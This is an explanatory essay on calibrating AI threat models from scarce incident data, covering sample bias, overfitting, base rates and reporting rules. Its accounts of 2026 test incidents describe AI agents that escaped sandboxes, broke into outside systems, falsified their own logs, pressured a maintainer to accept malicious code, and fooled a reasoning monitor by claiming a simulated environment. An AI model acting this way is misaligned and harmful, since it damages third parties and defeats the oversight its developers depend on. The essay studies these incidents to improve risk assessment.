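# Threat models calibrated on a handful of historical incidents, and the risk of overfitting

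## From incident to threat model

A threat model describes how a particular harm could happen, including who or what acts, the steps involved, and the conditions required. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers write threat models to decide what to test a new AI system for and how much risk it would pose after release. For example, a threat model might involve an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agent runs into an obstacle, finds a password it isn't allowed to use, uses it anyway, and copies files its operator meant to keep private.

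Some of the steps and probabilities in a threat model come from reasoning about what a system could do and some from experiments, but many come from past incidents, and few AI incidents are well documented. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) names the lack of historical data as one source of the uncertainty about advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with more than 100 contributing experts, found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remains limited for most risks. So analysts often calibrate a threat model on a handful of events, meaning that they set its parts and probabilities to agree with those events. Any handful of events has peculiarities, and a threat model that reproduces them may describe past incidents very well but the next system badly.

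### What the words mean

Security specialists use "threat model" in a fairly narrow sense. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines threat modelling as anticipating how various threat actors might use advanced AI to cause harm and mapping the paths they could take. Touzet and colleagues also tie the term to an adversary who intends harm. They call the wider activity risk modelling, which consists of building scenarios (the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm) and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. AI safety researchers use "threat model" more loosely. An entry on the forum LessWrong calls it "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out". The loose sense suits harms with no human adversary, such as the agent with the password. The division between scenario and estimate is still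 worth keeping, because the steps in a threat model can be right even when the probability assigned to them is badly wrong.

An incident is a recorded event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its approved limits. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Official and academic definitions put the boundary in different places:

- Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, keep "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm. They file near misses under "AI hazards".
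- Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. They add that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025.
- NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from three US agencies for standards, intelligence and cyber defence, has a category of "control incident" that requires no outside harm at all. It covers significant actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take them. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI.)

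Suppose an agent uses a stray password inside its developer's own test network and nobody is harmed. The OECD paper would class this as a hazard at most. Wei and Heim would call it a near miss, and therefore an incident, if it could have caused harm. The US agencies would probably call it a control incident. The number of incidents therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

The base rate of an event is how often it occurs in a stated population, called the reference class, before anyone considers the specifics of the case at hand. If a company's agents carry out 300,000 jobs in a year and three of them end in unauthorised access, the base rate is one in 100,000. If a software tool failed in 6,000 of those jobs, and all three incidents were among them, the base rate in that smaller class is one in 2,000. Both rates are correct, but someone has to decide which class the next job belongs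 to, because that can't be calculated from the rates.

Calibration has a second, stricter meaning in statistics. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a paper on medical prediction, defines it as the agreement between the number of events a model estimates and the number that occur. Among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. In the paper's example, researchers tested two formulas for predicting heart disease on two million British patients. The formulas ranked patients by risk almost equally well, but one overestimated the risk. At a 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the better-calibrated formula.

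Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise check of this kind. No threat model of a serious AI harm is based on anywhere near 200 events. When analysts say they have calibrated such a model on past incidents, they can usually mean only that it agrees with the cases they fitted it to, which doesn't show whether it would agree with new ones.

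The last basic term is the safety evaluation, a test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Evaluations also start from a threat model, which lists what testers should look for. In a separate technical report, the Frontier Model Forum describes evaluations as structured tests of a model's capabilities in a given domain and treats threat modelling as their foundation.

### Three incidents and a low rating

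The hypothetical company with 300,000 jobs a year uses agents to repair software for clients. In March, an agent working on a billing program finds a database password in a settings file and opens customer records unrelated to its job. Similar incidents occur at other clients in June and September. Nobody loses any data. The company asks its analysts what went wrong and whether the next version of the agent will do it again.

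The analysts have these three cases because a monitoring program raises an alarm whenever an agent uses a password it wasn't assigned. An agent that got around a restriction by emailing a client's employee and asking for the file would not have triggered the alarm. All three incidents may therefore involve passwords because that is what the alarm detects, and the analysts could easily mistake this for a pattern in how agents behave.

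They then write down twenty features of each job and look for what the incidents have in common. They find five things: a software tool had failed shortly before, the job had run for more than six hours, it was night, the code was in Python, and the instructions mentioned a deadline. Chance alone could produce this many matches. Suppose that each of the twenty features occurs in half of all jobs and has no bearing on the behaviour. The chance that all three incidents have a given feature, or all lack it, is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four, so we would expect about five matches among twenty features. A match is even more likely when the feature is common. If four jobs in five run past six hours, the chance that all three of these did is 0.8³, or about 51%. Finding out whether the five features matter would require comparing the incidents with ordinary jobs in which nothing went wrong, and nobody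 pulled those records.

The analysts choose the tool failure as the cause from among the five features. They may be right, since a blocked agent would look for a workaround. But the deadline would explain the three cases equally well, as would the deadline combined with the long running time. The analysts can't use the incidents to decide between these explanations, so they choose the one that makes the best story.

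Engineers now build a test of 200 practice jobs in which a tool fails and a password sits in a settings file. The suspected cause was general (blocked agents overstep their limits), but the test copies the specific details of the three incidents. An agent might pass the test by leaving every password alone and still take over a browser session that an employee forgot to close.

The new system uses the password in none of the 200 jobs, but three explanations would produce that result. Training may have removed the tendency to overstep. It may have removed only this version of the tendency, which is more likely if the engineers trained the system on jobs resembling the test. Or the system may have recognised the practice jobs as practice, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

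Finally, the company rates the new system's overall risk of unauthorised access as low, although the test covered only one route to it. The new system also runs jobs that last for days and hands parts of them to other agents, which none of the three incidents involved.

A fourth incident occurs in the spring, at midday, with no tool failure and no deadline. An agent asks a second agent with wider permissions to fetch a file that the first cannot open. Statisticians would call this a held-out case because it played no part in building the model and can therefore test it. The threat model fails the test, although a sensible team might have taken every step that led to the rating.

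Real procedures have the same links. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to the company's risk assessments. OpenAI runs evaluations on the threats that its threat modelling has identified, compares the results with tiers of capability, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, which is the inference that went wrong at the invented company. OpenAI builds in margins by drawing on outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release, and by treating a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. These margins should help when a test understates a known danger, but they probably help less with a danger that no threat model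 covers.

### Four problems that go by one name

In hindsight, someone might say the invented company overfitted its threat model. That could mean any of four things, which call for different fixes.

The company had three incidents in a year, which would be too few to estimate the underlying rate reliably even with a perfect alarm and a simple question. The next year could easily bring one or five even if nothing changed. More cases would help, and so would stating how wide the range of plausible rates is.

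The threat model's cases were also a biased sample, because they came from one alarm. Thirty more incidents from that alarm would have made the analysts more confident that passwords were the problem. CHARGE-AF, a formula for predicting the heart rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, is a similar case from medicine. Its developers used data from people in the community, whose risk was low. *Against reflexive recalibration* recounts that Ashburner and colleagues tried the formula on high-risk stroke patients at an academic hospital and found that its estimates fitted poorly. They attributed this to the difference in underlying risk, which more data from the community would not have removed.

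A threat model that includes too much detail from past incidents can overfit. In the strict sense, overfitting means fitting accidental features of the cases used to build a model, so that it does worse on new ones. Van Calster and colleagues trace it to a modelling strategy that is too complex for the available data. *Description, prediction and causation*, a work on methods for studying child development, describes a demonstration in which a researcher generated 100 cases with 51 unrelated random variables, then used 50 of the variables to predict the other one. The formula appeared to explain 60% of the variation, although no true relationship existed. A formula using only the four best predictors still appeared to explain 18%, with a very small p-value, which usually indicates that chance would rarely produce such a result.

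Van Calster and colleagues also write that an overfitted formula gives new patients risk estimates that are too extreme, too high for those at high risk and too low for those at low risk. Similarly, if the invented company had built all five shared features into its threat model, it would have watched overnight Python jobs closely and let midday ones run with little scrutiny.

The standard defence against overfitting is to fit the model on one part of the data and test it on the other, as *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* explains for brain scans. With three incidents, holding one out leaves two to learn from. Van Calster and colleagues recommend simpler models for small datasets, but they warn that a model can also be too simple, and they consider it reasonable in such cases to develop no model at all. A company about to release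 a product does not really have that last option, since it has to judge the risk anyway.

The world may also have changed since the cases occurred. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment, where European clinics moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more of them for later. A formula that predicted success accurately under the old practice can become inaccurate even if it never contained a mistake. Similarly, the invented company's threat model might have been right about the old agent, which worked alone, but the new agent could ask a colleague.

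Only the excess of detail is overfitting in the strict sense, but any of the four problems can make a risk rating wrong, and they often occur together. More incidents of the same kind would reduce the scarcity and support a more detailed model, but they would not correct a biased alarm and would help little if the system no longer resembles the one in the records.

### Why analysts use incidents anyway

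Incidents can mislead in many ways, but threat models reasoned from first principles alone are often conjecture, with nothing to check them against. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that incident records supply evidence from actual events, which debates about advanced AI have often lacked, and give evaluators real behaviour to test for. Wei and Heim list further uses, including identifying new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers.

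Incidents also contain steps that few people would have thought to include in a threat model beforehand. In Hoefer's main example, a model being tested at the AI company Anthropic could not load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there.

Waiting for a bigger sample also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers who must decide before strong evidence exists. If they act, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless, and if they wait, they may leave serious harms unchecked. A single incident can help them a good deal, because it is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. The visa applications showed that a model can wander from a practice page to a live one. It is much harder to learn from one case, or even three, how often models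 do this, what triggers it, and whether the next model will do it too.

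## How AI incidents enter the record and which ones are missing

An event becomes a data point only if someone looks at what the system did, recognises that something went wrong, reports it, and describes it in enough detail for others to use. Some events drop out at each step. If half of the remaining events dropped out each time, one in sixteen would reach the record.

If all kinds of incidents went unrecorded at the same rate, an analyst could correct the count by multiplying by sixteen, but the rates are rarely the same. Suppose that agents overstep their limits 100 times by contacting outside websites and 100 times by misusing files inside their own company. Network alarms and complaints from website owners bring 40 of the website cases into the record, but only four of the file cases are recorded. The website problem would then look ten times as common as the file problem, and an analyst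 couldn't detect the mistake from the 44 recorded cases.

In 2026 several organisations discovered AI agents acting outside the limits of their tests, and some of these organisations published how they found out. Their accounts show how much the recording of incidents depends on who was looking and why.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had run more than 17,000 automated actions against its systems within hours. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its models. The company had been measuring their hacking ability in a closed environment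 with the usual safeguards off. The models got out through an unknown software flaw, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI writes that its security team had also noticed the unusual activity.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. In each one, a model doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which asks it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network, gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using, had noticed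 them, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach, so the incidents might have remained undiscovered without OpenAI's disclosure.

That search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to do the searching, and the agent passed over a set of transcripts (logs of what a model did) from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts and found the incident in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

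The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered its incident on July 28, when a general security alarm flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access but had no monitoring designed to watch this kind of test in real time. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. In ten runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment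 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats this count.

Smaller events can stay hidden longer. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to complete tasks on random websites, and on July 18 it sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip entered police records, but the email about it went to a spam folder. Nobody at the police department or Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later.

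### What the searches could find

These incidents appear to increase suddenly in July 2026 if they are dated by disclosure, but Anthropic's cases occurred as far back as January. Some of the apparent increase therefore came from more searching. The behaviour may well have become more common too, since the models had become more capable, but no earlier search on the same scale exists for comparison.

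The size of the outbreak also depends on whether an analyst counts incidents, actions, runs or agents. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in its ten runs but treated them as one incident, because most belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, four of which involved attacks on the same organisation. The Hugging Face intrusion counts as one incident, but about 700 agents took part, according to METR findings reported by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In total, there were six incidents involving more than 700 agents.

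The denominators differ just as much. AISI's nine of 43 runs is 21%, while the six runs in Anthropic's first search are about one in 23,500. Anthropic's figure includes every run in its cyber evaluations where the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. AISI's covers one hard challenge with the internet open by design, and is imprecise because it rests on only nine cases. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't show that one organisation tested more carefully than the other.

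The scan of 481 million transcripts recovered all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which is good evidence that its logs contain few, if any, others like them. It is weaker evidence about incidents that look different, because the first pass selected for signs of internet access and could have missed an agent that misused something on an internal network. The result also applies only to events "of similar or worse severity". *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, describes a number of milder cases. Models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious, but analysts studying how agents come to overstep their limits would want them in the sample.

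A worse problem arises when a model's behaviour affects whether anyone recognises the incident. Anthropic tested whether several of its monitoring programs would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One set of monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught two of them but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted that reasoning. A record compiled by such a monitor would tend to leave out incidents in which the model rationalised its behaviour most convincingly. In the Hugging Face case, according to Mission Local's account of METR's report, the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. Investigators noticed, but more skilful falsification would have removed evidence from the record.

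All four of Anthropic's incidents came from evaluations built by one partner. In each, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise with no stated limits on where to search and involved a single copy of Claude working alone, and each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. An analyst with only these four cases might conclude that agents overstep when their operators misinform them, that they act alone, and that they don't hide evidence.

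AISI's tests contradict most of that. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent behind it edited its earlier activity to appear harmless. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and was also the model in one of Anthropic's four incidents, so the results differed mostly because the tests did. Anthropic is probably right that its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But a threat model centred on misconfiguration would have missed the OpenAI and AISI cases, because OpenAI's models broke out of an environment with no direct internet access and AISI never meant to seal its environment.

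All six serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests with safeguards disabled. That may be because models are most likely to attack something in such tests. It may also be because laboratories keep complete logs of their tests and had a reason to reread them that summer. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but few businesses that use AI agents could carry out a review like Anthropic's, and no one can tell from the record what such reviews would find.

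### Public databases

Researchers outside the laboratories mostly work from public collections. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor introduced in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021). Anyone can submit an event, usually with news articles about it, and editors decide whether to include it. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching the news automatically. Both collections help researchers learn what kinds of harm have occurred, and they keep events from being forgotten. But neither is a random sample of AI failures, and neither could have listed the Anthropic incidents before July 30, because there was no news coverage of them to collect.

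A database built on voluntary submissions and journalism will over-represent events with a visible victim, a well-known company or a strange story. A chatbot that insults a customer on video is far more likely to be recorded than an agent that quietly copies the wrong file at an accounting firm, even if the copying error is much more common and matters more for the next threat model. A rise in the number of entries could reflect more failures, more AI in use, more reporters on the subject or more volunteers submitting articles, and readers can't tell which from the entries alone.

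The level of detail is uneven too. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of one of its incidents, which lets outsiders check the company's reading of events, but withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. Its October report on milder cases leaves out names and some particulars for similar reasons, partly at the request of the organisations concerned. These decisions are sensible, but they leave the record with a complete log of one incident and only a paragraph on another. Descriptions can also go out of date. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but in September it withdrew much of that judgement. A database entry copied from the July post would therefore give an explanation the company no longer holds.

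Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that without standards for reporting and analysing incidents, transparency efforts will be unreliable. They also point to a large group of systems that developers can't observe. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the company never sees the logs. By early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for environments without constraints. Almost everything known about the summer's incidents comes from closed models monitored by a developer or a government institute, so the record contains very little about these other agents.

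### Legal duties to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, since it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill or a journalist's interest. A California law known as SB 53 has required such reports since January 2026. Large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury.

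SB 53 did not require the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law covers a limited set of events, such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation, and the intrusion took place during an evaluation. Mission Local also reported that the law did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta. A spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

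An agency that receives a report of every test anomaly will struggle to find the serious ones, and companies may test less adventurously if they must report each surprise. These are reasons for a high reporting threshold, but a threshold based on outcomes excludes the events that would help most in building a threat model before a disaster. AISI's agent, for example, failed because a human reviewer refused a piece of code, but its behaviour up to that point would have been the same if the reviewer had approved it.

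Even a reported incident may not reach outside analysts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes in its summary of SB 53 that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. California could therefore have the best record of incidents without improving any public threat model. It may also have received few reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

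Other jurisdictions leave different gaps. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Matias and Zhang write that New York's new law gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would have covered most of the summer's events, if someone had noticed them. Anthropic took six months or more to discover one incident, and a duty to report within 15 days of discovery would not have led to an earlier report.

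Voluntary investigations also have limits, even when outsiders take part. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a detailed report on the Hugging Face intrusion in late August. Their access covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The report therefore contains a lot of detail about what the agents did but almost none about what the company knew and when, and a threat model based on it would probably describe agents better than organisations.

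A company's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that this didn't mean other developers had had none. By September, Meta had also disclosed incidents.

### The shuttle flights with no damage

Even if every AI incident were recorded and fully described, analysts would still lack records of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Leaving those runs out can completely hide a cause. The standard example comes from the space shuttle.

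On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a long teleconference about launching Challenger the next morning, when the forecast was for 31°F. Some engineers feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. Hot gas had damaged these seals on several earlier flights, so the participants looked at the temperatures of those flights. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reconstructed the data in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). The shuttle had flown 24 times, and crews had recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights and could inspect them. These seals were damaged on seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F.

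Those seven temperatures show little. Damage occurred on cool days and warm ones, and the two flights with more than one damaged seal were the coldest of the seven and the warmest. The participants had left out the 16 undamaged flights because they thought such flights carried no information about temperature. Adding them changes the picture:

| Temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
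| --- | --- | --- |
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four being among the seven damaged flights would have been about 1 in 250.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used all 23 flights to estimate how the probability of damage changed with temperature, and then the chance that damage would cause both the first seal in a joint and its backup to fail. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for a 60°F day would have lowered it to about 2%. The 13% is an extrapolation, since no shuttle had launched below 53°F, and a different curve through the same points would give a different number. But the evidence that damage was more likely in colder weather didn't depend on the extrapolation, and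 it was available the night before the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

Analysts of an AI incident can make the same mistake. AISI reports that in some of its runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks an apparently impossible task makes an agent somewhat more likely to break the rules, although in some runs an agent overstepped even with workable instructions. The nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions can't show on their own how much the error mattered. Suppose it was present in six of them. If it was also present in 23 of the 34 runs in which Mythos 5 stayed within its limits, the proportions would be nearly identical (67% and 68%), and the error would not explain the difference in behavior. If it was present in only five of the 34, it would be a likely cause.

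AISI can make that comparison because it kept the logs of all 43 runs. A database that lists only incidents doesn't allow it. Neither do reports to California, which must include the nature and date of an incident but not the number of similar runs that went well. GovAI recommends that governments specify which data AI developers must preserve. For this kind of analysis, those data would have to include logs from ordinary runs, which a company short of storage would otherwise have the least reason to keep.

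## What a few events say about how often something happens

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of the 43 runs that AISI logged, or 21%. If AISI repeated the exercise with the same model and challenge, the count might easily be six or twelve, which would be 14% or 28%. A threat model needs the long-run rate, and nine cases can only narrow that rate to a range in which a count of nine would be unsurprising.

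### Nine runs and four incidents

Statisticians often calculate that range with a method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It takes each possible rate in turn, works out how many of the 43 runs would go wrong on average, and keeps the rate if nine lies within 1.96 standard deviations of that average, a band that should contain about 95% of results. At a true rate of 35%, the average would be 15 and the standard deviation about three, so nine is just close enough. At a little over 11%, the average would be about five and the standard deviation about two, and nine is again just close enough. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 11% to 35%. With p = 9/43, n = 43 and z = 1.96, its two ends are

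(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Many textbooks calculate a 95% confidence interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this shortcut is unreliable when events are few. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs on the same challenge. The shortcut gives an interval of −3% to 8%, which includes impossible negative rates. Wilson's method gives 0.5% to 15%.

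Both methods treat the runs as independent, but some of these runs shared accounts. If that overlap reduced the information in the 43 runs to that of 20 independent ones, the interval for Mythos 5 would widen to about 9% to 43%. Even that range applies only to Mythos 5 on this challenge, with the internet open and the safeguards off. AISI writes that it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The interval doesn't account for differences between models or tasks, so an analyst who applies it to another model or task could be wrong by far more than its width.

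When there are thousands or millions of runs but few events, analysts usually use the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur when the average number is known. Anthropic found four incidents. An exact 95% interval for the underlying average extends from 1.1, where four or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 10.2, where four or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. So even if a company recorded every incident and counted four, its underlying average could be anywhere from about a quarter of that to two and a half times as much.

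This interval is also too narrow if the four incidents share a cause, as they may well do. All four happened in environments from the same partner, and Anthropic's July report attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. If that misunderstanding lay behind all four, the analyst has observed only one event, and the interval for one event runs from 0.03 to 5.6. At four incidents per misunderstanding, that is an average of 0.1 to 22 incidents. Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes that the next misunderstanding would also cause exactly four.

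### When nothing has gone wrong

The other five models in AISI's exercise did nothing unsanctioned in 44 runs between them. Their true rate could still be above zero, and statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit. If a model oversteps at rate p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 44 clean runs the limit is about 7%, so the five models could overstep in one run out of 15 and still have about a 5% chance of producing this record.

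The 7% applies to the five models combined. If they had about nine runs each, the limit for any one of them would be about 28% (with so few runs, the exact calculation gives a little less than 3/n). That is higher than the 21% for Mythos 5. A model that overstepped as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of not overstepping in nine runs, so the test gives little reassurance about any one of the five.

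The invented company with the password problem made the same mistake on a larger scale. By the rule of three, 200 clean practice jobs mean the new agent's misuse rate in jobs with a failed tool could still be as high as 1.5%. At 6,000 such jobs a year, that is up to 90 incidents, compared with three under the old agent. The old agent would have passed the same test nine times out of ten, unless the practice jobs were more tempting than real ones. The company would have needed about 6,000 clean practice jobs to show with 95% confidence that the new agent was better.

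### What the analyst believed beforehand

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates that represents their beliefs before seeing the data, and then updates it using the incident counts. An analyst with no strong views might use the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k incidents in n runs, the estimated chance that the next run goes wrong is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if the analyst had also seen one bad run and one good one. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that adds half a run of each kind, which gives (k + ½)/(n + 1). He chose it so that the answer would stay the same if the analyst worked with, for example, the logarithm of the rate instead of the rate itself.

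A third analyst might begin as a sceptic who thinks such behaviour is rare, and give that belief the weight of 100 earlier runs with one incident among them. The three analysts would then reach these estimates:

| Runs that went wrong | Laplace | Jeffreys | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 44 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 9 of 43 | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| 900 of 4,300 | 21% | 21% | 20% |

With 900 incidents, the prior hardly affects the estimate. With nine, the sceptic's estimate is a third of the others', and the data alone aren't enough to tell who is right. With none, Laplace's estimate is about twice Jeffreys's, and it stays about twice as large however many more runs pass without an incident. After a million such runs, Laplace's estimate would be about one in a million and Jeffreys's about one in two million.

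People most want a number for rare disasters, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior and the way of counting. Suppose an analyst uses Laplace's formula to estimate the chance that AI will cause a disaster next year that kills a million people. No such disaster has happened in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop gave the field its name in 1956, so the formula gives 1/72, or 1.4%. If the analyst counts only the four years since ChatGPT's release, the formula gives 1/6, or 17%. The evidence is the same, but the later starting date makes the estimate twelve times as high.

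### Which denominator to use

Choosing a starting date means choosing a reference class, and the estimate changes with the choice. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main interpretations of probability have their own versions of this "reference class problem", although philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability by how often something happens. He includes the subjectivist interpretation, which defines probability as a person's degree of belief, so an analyst can't escape the problem by becoming a Bayesian.

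The 2026 incidents show how much a rate can depend on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. Its wider scan found four in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 8 per billion. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, even though Anthropic was counting the same kind of event and three of the incidents appear in both counts. The upper end of a 95% interval for either rate is only about ten to fifteen times the lower end. These intervals account for the small number of incidents but not for the choice of denominator, which has a far larger effect here.

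Test results widen the spread further. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, a capture-the-flag task with no solution inside its stated scope, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Question it helps with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 | about 80% of runs | What does this model do when it meets this particular trap? |
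| AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 | 21% of runs | How often does it overstep on a hard task with the internet open? |
| Anthropic's first search | 2 incidents per 100,000 runs | How many incidents would another batch of similar cyber evaluations bring? |
| Anthropic's wider scan | 8 incidents per billion transcripts | How many would turn up in everything the company logs? |

The highest rate in the four sources is about a hundred million times the lowest, mostly because the conditions differed. The sources also define a bad outcome slightly differently, but that can't account for a gap this large. The wider scan included training environments, the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Most of these offered no opportunity for this kind of incident. If Anthropic had added another billion harmless logs, the rate would have fallen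 by about two-thirds without any model becoming safer.

A transcript is also a poor unit of exposure. The runs that ended in incidents each lasted about 10 hours or more, while a subagent's log may cover a few minutes. Counting hours instead of transcripts would probably raise the wider scan's rate relative to the others.

An accounting firm cannot use any of the four rates to estimate how likely its own agent is to break into another company's systems. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that the tests turned off. This is a reasonable argument about causes, but none of the rates directly supports it because none comes from ordinary use.

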